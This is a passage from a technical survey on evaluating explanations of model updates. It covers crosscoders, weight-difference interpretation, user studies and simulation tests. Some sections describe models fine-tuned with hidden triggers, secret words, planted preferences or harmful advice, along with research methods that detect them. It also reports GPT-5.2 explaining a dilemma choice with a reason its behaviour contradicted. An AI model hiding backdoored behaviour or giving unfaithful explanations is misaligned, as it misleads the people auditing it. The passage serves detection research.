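In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) test explanations by prediction instead. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each a decision tree that uses one to four of ten named fields. They trained a third of the models to add a true explanation to their answers, a third to explain a rule that shared no fields with the real one, and a third to give no explanation.

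The test has three steps:

1. An interpretability tool analyses the model on ten random cases.
2. GPT-5.1 receives the model's answers to those cases and the tool's output, and writes down a rule.
3. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other cases. The score is the share of its predictions that match the model's decisions.

A separate model does the last step, so only what the written rule states can help it. The baseline uses the same procedure with the ten answers but no tool. The table gives average accuracy, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

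| Information besides the ten answers | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
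| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

Only the two gradient methods beat the ten answers alone in every column. The gradient measures how much a small change in the representation of each field would move the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching, a related method, also gives each field a score. The gains are small, since 4.7 points is about four more correct predictions out of 90. When a model had learned to explain itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked better than these methods.

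Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $G$ be the amount by which the tool's output raises the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Let $I$ be the information about the model's decision on a new case that this output adds to the case itself, the ten answers and the model's own explanation. Then

$$G \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

If $I$ is zero, the tool cannot help a perfect predictor.

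However, some of the measured gain could come from tools that help GPT-5.1 make better use of the ten answers it already has. A simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with those answers scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, without looking inside the model. Its 78.5% almost equals the 78.7% from relevance patching, although the program had the advantage of knowing that the rules were trees.

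Accuracy also understates what the gradient methods find. Zhong and colleagues used the F1 score to measure whether the written rule mentions the right fields. Relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4% for models without explanations. For the most complex rules, F1 rose by 22.7 points but accuracy rose by less than 4. Those rules contain 15 separate tests, and knowing the right four fields doesn't reveal all the thresholds.

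A further analysis suggests why the other tools failed. Whether a field was part of the rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only an extra 2% for the logit lens. Which field it was explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, so the logit lens mostly picked up the content of the question. Damage to the models may also have contributed, since Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on Pando models whose general ability had improved after retraining.

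All these tools read only the fine-tuned model. A next test would be to run them on the original Gemma as well and subtract the results. If both models represent the field names similarly, most of that 47% would cancel out, and the logit lens might do better. For updates to a model that already makes sensible decisions, the evaluator should also score predictions separately on cases where the two models disagree. Otherwise, a good description of the old model would be enough to predict most cases correctly.

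### Features wrongly labelled as new

A crosscoder promises a more direct explanation, namely a list of features that only the new model has. It rebuilds both models' activations from one set of features. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ on a text $x$, but a separate direction for each model:

$$h_{\mathrm{old}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{old}} + b^{\mathrm{old}}, \qquad h_{\mathrm{new}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{new}} + b^{\mathrm{new}}$$

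If $d_j^{\mathrm{old}}$ has length zero, the crosscoder doesn't use that feature for the old model. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that fine-tuning had created the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a zero length is often a side effect of how the crosscoder learns.

To keep the number of active features small, the standard method adds a penalty proportional to

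$$f_j(x)\,\big(\|d_j^{\mathrm{old}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\mathrm{new}}\|_2\big)$$

This penalty can erase a weak feature from one model, a problem called *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the new model and 0.4 in the old one. If the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.8 times the length, the best length is the true strength minus 0.4, which is 0.6 for the new model and 0 for the old one. The feature then looks new even though the old model also has it.

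The other problem is *latent decoupling*, where the crosscoder represents a concept with one feature for the new model and different features for the old one. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because a shared feature with a direction of length 1 for each model adds $f_j(x)(1 + 1)$ to the penalty, the same amount as two separate features of length 1.

The researchers' test for both problems is *latent scaling*. It takes the feature's direction in the new model and finds the multiple that best fits the old model's activations:

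$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{old}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\mathrm{new}} - h_{\mathrm{old}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{old}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{new}}}$$

The same calculation with the new model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\mathrm{new}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example, the two multiples are 0.4/0.6 and 1/0.6, so their ratio is 0.4, the true relative strength.

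To find out which problem occurred, the researchers repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and on the part it missed. The feature has shrunk if it turns up in the missed part, and other features are representing it if it turns up in the reconstructed part.

They applied this test to Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, and most of them failed. A *BatchTopK* crosscoder keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and does not penalise length. It labelled fewer features as chat-specific, but most of those passed. An evaluator should therefore run latent scaling on any new features from a standard crosscoder before interpreting them.

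Passing the test still doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the feature. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now activates in different situations.

### Adding and removing the reported difference

A feature can be specific to the new model without contributing to the change in behaviour. To test whether selected features contributed, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own, using *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

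At the start of a response, adding all of the BatchTopK crosscoder's features removed 78% of the divergence. Of the 3,176 features it ranked as most chat-specific, the higher-ranked half removed 50% on its own and the lower-ranked half only 6%, so the ranking picks out features that matter. With the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific removed no more of the divergence than the rest.

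The same test can measure how much of the change the features cover. Over whole responses, all the features together removed 59% of the divergence, while the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct removed slightly more. A list of features can therefore be accurate and still omit a large part of the change.

*Delta-Crosscoder* applies causal tests to narrow fine-tuning, where the change may be too small for an ordinary crosscoder to spend features on. It reserves 80% of its features for differences between the models and adds a term to the training objective that rewards them for predicting those differences:

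$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h_{\mathrm{new}} - h_{\mathrm{old}}) - (W_{\mathrm{new}} - W_{\mathrm{old}})\, z_\Delta\big\|_2^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features, and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{new}}$ are their directions in each model.

The researchers tested the method on ten models that had been fine-tuned to state false facts, give harmful advice, keep a word secret or have a hidden preference for cats. For each model, they selected the three features whose direction vectors were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They then added or subtracted these features while the model generated text, and read the texts that activated them most.

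They also tested the features on the original models, which is more informative for a change explanation. The original Llama correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the cake-baking feature was added. For models trained on harmful advice, adding the main feature to the original model strongly increased harmful responses, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a smaller effect. Adding a feature tests whether it can produce the behaviour. Subtracting it tests how much the fine-tuned model relies on it, so the smaller effect suggests that the harmful advice doesn't depend on this feature alone.

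Delta-Crosscoder found a feature with a causal effect in each of the ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK versions succeeded on four each, although the paper's text lists five for one of them. When the researchers gave Delta-Crosscoder two identical copies of Llama, no feature stood out and none had an effect. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce spurious differences. One weakness is that the crosscoder's training data normally include the fine-tuning data, which an investigator may not have. The researchers report that leaving those data out did not qualitatively change the results.

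For a comparison with ADL, GPT-5.2 had to infer the fine-tuning from five texts and two steered responses, without questioning the models. Its answers received grades similar to ADL's best published ones, except on the cat-loving model, where ADL did better. The comparison is rough because the two sets of grades come from different procedures.

Causal tests need a suitable control direction. A random one is a poor baseline, according to the ADL paper, because most random directions hardly affect the model's later computation, so almost any real direction would look important by comparison. The paper instead uses differences between pairs of activations that the original model produced. Steering also needs controls, because adding a direction for cats to almost any model would probably make it write about cats, whether or not fine-tuning had affected that direction. Adding Delta-Crosscoder's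 feature to the original version of the cat-loving model made it mention dogs and dolphins as well as cats, so the feature did not fully reproduce the planted preference.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, set a stricter test. They try to rebuild the new model's ability inside the old one from parts that a person can interpret. Their model pairs consist of a base model and a version trained to reason at length. They first sort the reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and find a direction in the base model that brings out each kind. Then the base model solves mathematics problems while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where the two would choose different tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which direction to add. The score is the share of the gap in accuracy that this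 hybrid closes:

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{hybrid}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

The hybrid closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and about 11% for four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation adds new ones.

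The 76% strongly supports the first half of this conclusion, because so few directions could hardly supply the answers themselves. The 11% is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the base models lack the necessary steps or that the search failed to find the right directions. The share rose with model size, from almost nothing in the two smallest imitation-trained models to between 15% and 20% in the two largest.

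### Reading the change in the weights

Researchers can also train a model to describe a change in weights directly. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this with *Diff Interpretation Tuning* in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 small changes to a model, each of which made it bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only after a secret code. They trained a single low-rank adapter on 4,660 of these changes. When they attach the adapter to a changed model and ask what topic the model was trained on, it should name the topic without being given the code.

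For the remaining 100 changes, an LLM judge rated how well the answers matched the true topics on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for Qwen3-4B was 4.76. Asking the changed model directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing from its responses to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. When those questions included the secret code, the guesses were about as good as the adapter's answers, so the method's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the trigger. The method also scored 4.58 on an unfamiliar kind of trigger, an invisible character at a random place in the question.

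However, the adapter did not transfer to another task. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of news stories that a model had learned. Each adapter did well on its own task and close to the baseline on the other:

| Adapter for Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
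| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The high scores therefore show that the method can read a change of a kind it was trained on. An investigator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect also doesn't know which adapter to use. The researchers think more varied training data might help. Another version of the adapter, trained to report the secret code instead of the topic, failed on all 100 test changes for each of five models. So even on the kind of change it was trained on, the method could identify the hidden topic but not the code that triggers it.

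A fluent description can also come from the describer's general knowledge and not from the weights. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tested for this by swapping in the wrong adapter. They studied *skill documents*, which instruct a model how to handle a class of tasks, and adapters that replace such a document. Their aim was to recover the document from the adapter. A judge checked each recovered document against a list of $m$ key instructions in the original:

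$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big(\mathbb{1}[\text{fully stated}_i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{partly stated}_i]\Big)$$

If a document fully states four of ten instructions and partly states two more, its coverage is 50%. The researchers then repeated the test with an adapter for a different skill attached. If the method extracts information from the adapter, coverage should fall to almost zero.

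| Method | Coverage with the right adapter | Coverage with a wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Running the adapter, with keywords and retrieved text | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Running the adapter alone | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Writing from retrieved instructions | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Writing from retrieved instructions and a learned encoding of the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |

The last two methods have almost the same coverage with the right adapter, but the test with a wrong one shows that the method in the bottom row doesn't use its encoding of the weights. Its writer also receives keywords and retrieved instructions, which probably supply what it gets right. Even for the two methods that run the adapter, 39% of the recovered instructions had no support in the original.

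These results come from adapters trained mostly to reproduce the document. When adapters were trained only on answers to requests, and never on the document, the same writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. These adapters did contain the skill, since attaching them gave the model about half the benefit of the original document. Ordinary fine-tuning is more like training on answers alone.

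For such adapters, Swadha and colleagues had an agent compare the original and adapted models on real tasks and write a skill document from the differences. In a text-based household game, these documents raised the original model's success rate from 25.4% to 58.1%, while the adapted model reached 81.3%. But documents written after studying the wrong adapter raised it to 52.1%, and the 6-point difference was within the margin of error. A capable agent can work out how to heat a mug and put it on a shelf without studying the right adapter, so a document can be useful without describing the adapter. On a task with arbitrary formatting conventions that nobody could guess, documents based on the right adapter produced 21.2% exact matches, compared with none for the wrong adapter.

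The opposite failure also occurred when the researchers trained two adapters to insert a pointless step into the household game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent stated the correct hidden rule in its document in 10 of 12 sessions, but the small model that had to follow the document won games while obeying the rule only 0.5% of the time for one rule and 5.3% for the other. Scoring the document only by how it changed that model's play would have made a correct explanation look almost worthless.

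## Testing whether explanations of change help people

A correct explanation of an update can still be useless to the person who reads it. Suppose the bank's loan officer learns that the new model gives more weight to age. This might help the officer predict which decisions will change, judge whether the update is an improvement, or decide when to follow the new model's advice. Or it might only make the officer feel well informed.

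### Four outcomes

A study should measure these outcomes separately, because an explanation can improve one without improving the others. An officer who correctly predicts that the new model will reject more older applicants may still not know whether the bank should adopt it.

| Outcome | What the person does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Says where the new model will answer differently | The models' actual answers agree |
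| Judgement | Accepts or refuses the update | The accepted model performs better |
| Reliance | Follows or overrules the model's advice on single cases | The person follows right advice and overrules wrong advice |
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation | Nothing, because a rating has no right answer |

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure but a poor substitute for the other three. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when their understanding was tested.

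In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether people's ratings of explanations were related to how accurately they could predict a model's output. People rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and then predicted the model's output on an altered input. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. For data about people's incomes, the range was −2.6 to 5.3. Ratings and accuracy may be weakly related, but an evaluator could not use these ratings to choose the most helpful explanation.

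### Judging updates in a gridworld

Artelt and colleagues left a user study of their counterfactual comparisons to future work, and none seems to have followed. The closest study, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), tested a different kind of explanation. It showed people the old and new versions of a game-playing agent side by side.

The agent moves around a grid, collects coloured balls and tries to reach a goal. It gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for every step. The researchers trained six *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, each with different weights on the balls and hazards. Participants first played three practice games. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and corrected any action they disagreed with. Software searched the trained policies close to the current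 one, picked the one that best matched all the corrections so far, and offered it as the update.

The researchers recruited 308 people online and kept 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They assigned the participants at random to four groups:

- The *control* group (69 people) read a notice that the agent had changed.
- The *same-board* group (62) watched both policies on the board where they had given their corrections.
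- The *random-board* group (76) watched both policies on a random choice from 18 evaluation boards.
- The *salient-contrast* group (73) watched both policies on a board where their scores differed most.

The three groups that saw a demonstration could accept or refuse each update, and the researchers warned them that updates could make the agent worse. A choice was correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over the 18 boards.

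| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Salient contrast helps people judge updates | Held: more correct choices than same-board (p = 0.003) and random-board (p < 0.0001) |
| It helps most when the update is harmful | Held: 72.7% correct on harmful updates, against 42.0% for same-board, with only a minor advantage on helpful ones |
| It gives people a more accurate view of the agent's ability | Partly held: more people let the agent play for them than in the random-board group (p = 0.02), but the differences from same-board (p = 0.068) and control (p = 0.078) were not significant |

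The most important result is for harmful updates. The reported test statistic is consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 with salient contrast and 29 out of 69 with the same board, a difference of 31 percentage points (95% interval about 15 to 46).

The overall comparison is less certain than its p-value suggests. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic cannot exceed the product of the two group sizes. With 73 and 62 people the maximum is 4,526, but the reported value is 24,771, so they must have counted every choice as a separate data point. Choices by the same person are not independent. This dependence matters less for the harmful updates, since there was only about one per person.

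The control group is a poor baseline because its participants could not refuse an update. Its 65% rate of "correct choices" is just the share of updates that helped. Its final agents scored 8.11 on average, compared with 9.77 for salient contrast, but some of that gap may come from the ability to refuse updates rather than from the demonstration. The random-board group, whose agents scored 9.02, is a fairer comparison.

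Solomon and colleagues attribute participants' approval of harmful updates to a belief that feedback always helps. Another possible explanation for the same-board result is that some participants judged the board in front of them correctly but were wrong about the rest. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the score on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65% improved the average over all boards.

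Choosing the board also requires both policies' scores, and a developer who has them could simply tell people which policy is better on average. Showing only the board with the biggest difference can mislead people. If the new policy loses by 1 point on each of 17 boards and wins by 10 on the last, people would see only the last board, although the new policy is worse overall. When nobody knows the right scoring rule, software could choose the board where the policies behave most differently, but the study did not test this.

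At the end, participants chose whether to play a round for a cash bonus themselves or have the agent play it. In the salient-contrast group, people who chose the agent had better agents than those who chose to play (p = 0.006). No other group showed this pattern. This difference in agent quality is better evidence of appropriate reliance than the number of people who chose the agent, because choosing a bad agent is a mistake.

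Ranking the explanations by satisfaction would have put a different one first. Average ratings were 4.98 for same-board, 4.90 for salient contrast and 4.61 for random-board, with no significant differences. People rated same-board significantly higher than salient contrast on whether the explanation showed how their feedback had changed the agent, even though the same-board group had approved 58% of the harmful updates.

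### Whether people notice an update

People may not realise that a model has changed unless they are told. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify portraits from the American Civil War with the help of facial recognition. Each person made eight searches, and each search used either a model from 2017 or a more accurate one from 2021, chosen at random. People then said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, even though the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one only 20.

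People reported a change in 57.0% of cases where the model had changed and in 61.6% of cases where it had not. These figures show only a tendency to answer "different", although Mohanty and colleagues describe people as better at identifying changes than at noticing when the model stayed the same. People did rate the new model as more accurate, so they could sense its quality without being able to tell when it had replaced the old one. Almost every search used a different portrait, which made the comparison harder, though people face the same difficulty with updates in ordinary use.

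A study of change explanations should tell every group that the model has changed. Otherwise, a benefit that seems to come from the explanation could come from the announcement alone.

### When only the explanations change

*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied a case very close to the bank's, in which an update changes the model's reasons but not its predictions. Participants made 30 decisions with advice from a model, and the researchers told them after the first 15 that the model was being updated. Each piece of advice came with the two features that had contributed most to it. In the second half, all participants got the same predictions for the same cases, but the features differed by group. One group saw the features the old model would have given, another saw about half of them, and the third saw almost none of them.

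One experiment, with 361 people, was about whether mushrooms are poisonous, which few people know how to judge. Two others, with 394 and 412 people, were about whether borrowers would repay a loan. In one of the loan experiments, the explanations changed from using features that people consider irrelevant, such as the month the borrower first opened a credit account, to using sensible ones, such as income. In the other, they changed from sensible features to irrelevant ones.

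None of the experiments showed a reliable effect on how often people's final answers matched the model's. In the loan experiments, however, people's feelings about the model changed. When the explanations became completely different and more sensible, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the group whose explanations stayed the same. When they became less sensible, it fell by 0.39. Self-reported trust rose by 0.27 and fell by 0.20 in the same two cases, although both intervals just include zero. In the mushroom experiment, neither satisfaction nor trust changed reliably, probably because people could not tell which features made sense.

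Participants liked a model less when it started to judge borrowers by the month in which they opened an account, but they followed its advice just as much. This should worry a bank, because a careful officer ought to check such a model's advice more often. However, the measure of adoption includes cases where people already agreed with the model before seeing its advice. Wang and Yin asked for an initial answer in every case, so measuring how often people switched after disagreeing would be more sensitive.

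People who noticed a larger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate, even though the degree of change had no effect on the model's predictions. A change explanation could lead people to make the same mistake just by making the update look substantial. Wang and Yin suggest highlighting what changed and explaining why, but did not test this.

### How a better model can make a worse team

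An update can do harm even when the new model is more accurate, because people learn where the old one makes mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a game in which online workers decide whether objects are defective. An assistant called Marvin recommends an answer. Accepting it earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong. Workers can instead have the correct answer computed, which earns nothing.

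Marvin starts out 80% accurate, and its mistakes follow a rule such as "all blue squares". After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raises its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new mistakes are a subset of the old ones, for example only small blue squares. For others, Marvin now gets some objects wrong that it used to get right. The first kind of update raised the team's earnings, but the second lowered them below what teams earned with the old, less accurate Marvin.

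In this game, knowing where the model's mistakes are is worth more than the extra accuracy. A worker who knows exactly when the 80% version is wrong can accept only its correct recommendations and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object, while a worker who accepts everything from the 85% version earns an average of only 1 cent.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

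$$C(h, h') = \frac{|\{i : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } h'(x_i) = y_i\}|}{|\{i : h(x_i) = y_i\}|}$$

A logistic regression trained on 5,000 examples predicted both credit risk and deaths in hospital better than one trained on 200, but its compatibility scores were only 0.66 and 0.40 respectively. On the hospital data, it misclassified 60% of the cases that the first model had got right.

The workers had to discover Marvin's new mistakes by losing money. With a good explanation of the change, they would have known immediately which objects to stop trusting Marvin on. The game is well suited to testing such explanations because it measures reliance directly, but Bansal and colleagues did not include a condition with one.

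### Simulation tests

Researchers usually measure how well people can predict a model's output with a simulation test. In *forward simulation*, people study explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of that input. For example, they might learn why a model rejected an applicant and then predict its decision if the applicant earned £10,000 more.

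Hase and Bansal added four controls that later studies should keep:

- They tested people on cases other than the explained ones, since many explanations give away the output. In the counterfactual test, the explanation was for the original input and not the altered one.
- They first measured accuracy with the same examples but no explanations.
- They chose cases so that the model was right half the time, which meant that people could not succeed by giving the correct answer themselves.
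- They required a prediction for every case, so that a method gained nothing from explanations that apply to only a few.

One study tested five explanation methods on 32 students and found only two clearly positive results. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (±8.8). A method that compares the input with a typical example raised their accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±8.6). A combination of several methods got some of the highest ratings but had no clear benefit. Practice may explain part of even the positive results, because everyone first took the test without explanations and then repeated it on the same cases.

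### People and language models as predictors

Two groups published simulation tests of language models in 2026, but only Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, report results from people. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The paper concludes that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, but so small a gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much clearer, and it is concerning because accuracy barely improved.

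The researchers gave the same task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. These gains are not directly comparable with the human result, because they cover explanations from three models and because the language models could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one type of question, below the 50% expected by chance, so some of its gain probably came from guessing more often. On the questions that people had also answered, the LLM judge's prediction matched the human prediction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

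Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used only language models as predictors. They asked 18 models to classify people from short profiles, for instance as likely or unlikely to have heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five models, most of them also among the 18, then predicted the answer for a real profile that differed in at most two features. The score adjusts for how much room there was to improve:

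$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation, and NSG stands for *normalised simulatability gain*. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.33. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37.

Some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve into the four men.

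Most of the gain did not depend on a model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 models' explanations with ones from other companies' models that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 0.359 to 0.317. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar result with questions about short passages. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved an LLM judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the reasoning gave the judge useful information about the passage rather than about Llama.

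Language models are useful for trying out test questions and discarding explanations that help nobody. These results don't justify using them in place of people, since the one direct comparison found little agreement between the two. But when the intended reader is itself a language model, as with the investigator agents used to test internal explanations, that model's accuracy is what the evaluator wants to know.

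### Scoring predictions about two models

All these simulation tests concern one model. To test an explanation of an update, an evaluator can show people an input and the old model's answer, and ask what the new model will answer. The evaluator needs to score inputs on which the models differ separately from inputs on which they agree. As with rules for where two classifiers disagree, overall accuracy is misleading when changes are rare, because someone who always predicts "no change" is nearly always right. That person scores 0% on the changed inputs and 100% on the unchanged ones, for an average of 50%, the same as someone who always predicts a change.

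Separate scores also help when an explanation contains information that fits any model. An explanation that describes the task well may help people predict both versions where they agree, but it cannot help in the same way where they disagree, because it leads people to predict the same answer for both.

The test should contain equal numbers of changed and unchanged inputs, or there will be too few changed ones to score. When there are only two possible decisions, exactly one model is wrong on each changed input. The evaluator should choose changed inputs so that the new model is right on half of them, which prevents people from succeeding by assuming that updates fix mistakes. The unchanged inputs should include cases that both models get right and cases that both get wrong.

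Testing people on an even mix of changed and unchanged predictions exaggerates how well they would do in practice. Suppose people recognise 80% of the inputs whose predictions changed and 90% of those whose predictions stayed the same. If predictions change for only 2% of real inputs, about 14% of the inputs people flag will have changed predictions.

Forward tests cannot detect an update that changes the reasons for a model's decisions but not the decisions themselves. To test for such an update, the evaluator can take an applicant whom both models reject, change the applicant's age or income, and ask participants what each model would now decide. The altered cases should again include some on which the models differ and some on which they agree.

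Two language models rarely give identical responses, so people need to predict a specific property, such as whether each model would recommend urgent care. The evaluator should run both models several times on each prompt and count the property as changed only if its rate clearly differs between them. Randomness in the responses also limits how high a predictor can score. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers could reach a normalised gain of only 0.78.

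### A study with three arms

None of the studies above compares a change explanation with separate explanations of the two models. That comparison matters because separate explanations are usually already available, and people can look for the differences themselves. A study of the bank's update could go as follows:

1. Prepare two updates of the same old model, one that improves its decisions and one that makes them worse. Assign each participant at random to one of the updates and one of the arms.
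2. Tell everyone that the model has changed, and show them 16 applications with both models' decisions.
3. Give the first arm nothing more. Give the second arm an explanation of the old model and one of the new, for instance two lists of feature importances. Give the third arm one explanation of the change, made with the same method. Allow equal time and record how much of it people use.
4. Show 20 new applications with the old model's decisions, 10 changed and 10 unchanged, and ask for the new model's decision on each.
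5. Ask whether the bank should adopt the update. Let all three arms refuse, and pay a bonus that depends on how well the chosen model performs.
6. Ask for decisions on further applications, before and after showing the new model's advice, which should be wrong in half of them. Score how often people follow right advice and how often they overrule wrong advice.
7. Ask for satisfaction last, so that the ratings cannot influence the other answers.

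If the change explanation helps people more than no explanation but no more than the two separate explanations, the extra work of producing it has achieved little, except perhaps saving reading time. Using a separate group for each condition is better here than testing the same people before and after, because people can't set aside an explanation they have already read.

### How many people the study needs

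Suppose 60% of predictions on changed inputs are correct with two separate explanations, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 70% with a change explanation. With a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the *power*), the number of independent judgements per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

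Several judgements from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives $m$ judgements, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of $1 + (m - 1)\rho$. Dividing by $m$ gives the number of people:

| Judgements on changed inputs per person | People per arm if ρ = 0.1 | People per arm if ρ = 0.3 |
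|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 99 | 156 |
| 10 | 68 | 131 |
| 20 | 52 | 119 |

The study described above has 10 changed inputs per person, so if the correlation is 0.1, it needs 68 people per arm, or 204 across the three arms. Each arm would then have 680 judgements on changed inputs instead of 353, but recruiting 68 people is much easier than recruiting 353. A small pilot can estimate the correlation. If the evaluator compares the change explanation with both other arms and halves the significance level for each comparison, the figure of 353 rises to 428.

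Small effects require very large samples to detect. Detecting a rise from 61.4% to 63.4%, like the one Hong and Roth measured with people, would take about 9,200 independent judgements in each of two separate groups.

The study could also miss effects on the decision to adopt or refuse the update, because each person makes it only once. With 68 people per arm, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to about 81%, but it would probably miss a rise to 70%. Showing each person several unrelated updates would give more decisions per person but make the session longer.

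## Control comparisons, judge checks and statistics

A change explanation can score well for reasons unrelated to the update. The method might report differences between any two models, or the judge might misread one model's responses more often than the other's. Control comparisons can reveal such errors, and most require few resources.

### Null pairs

A *null pair* consists of two models with no real difference of the kind under study. The simplest null pair is the same model used twice. For a language model, the evaluator samples two sets of responses to the same prompts, labels one "old" and the other "new", and runs the whole method on them, including the judge. The responses will differ because sampling is random, and a language model prompted to list the differences will usually find some. Suppose a method confirms 12 statements about the real update and 3 about the null pair. About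 a quarter of the 12 may be noise, but without the null pair the evaluator would report all of them as changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* ran a test of this kind, and its method found nothing in two identical copies of Llama.

Another null pair comes from retraining the old model on its old data with a new *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The two models may really differ, so a statement can describe a difference correctly but wrongly attribute it to new data. Retraining therefore tests whether the update is responsible for a difference, whereas sampling one model twice tests whether there is a difference at all.

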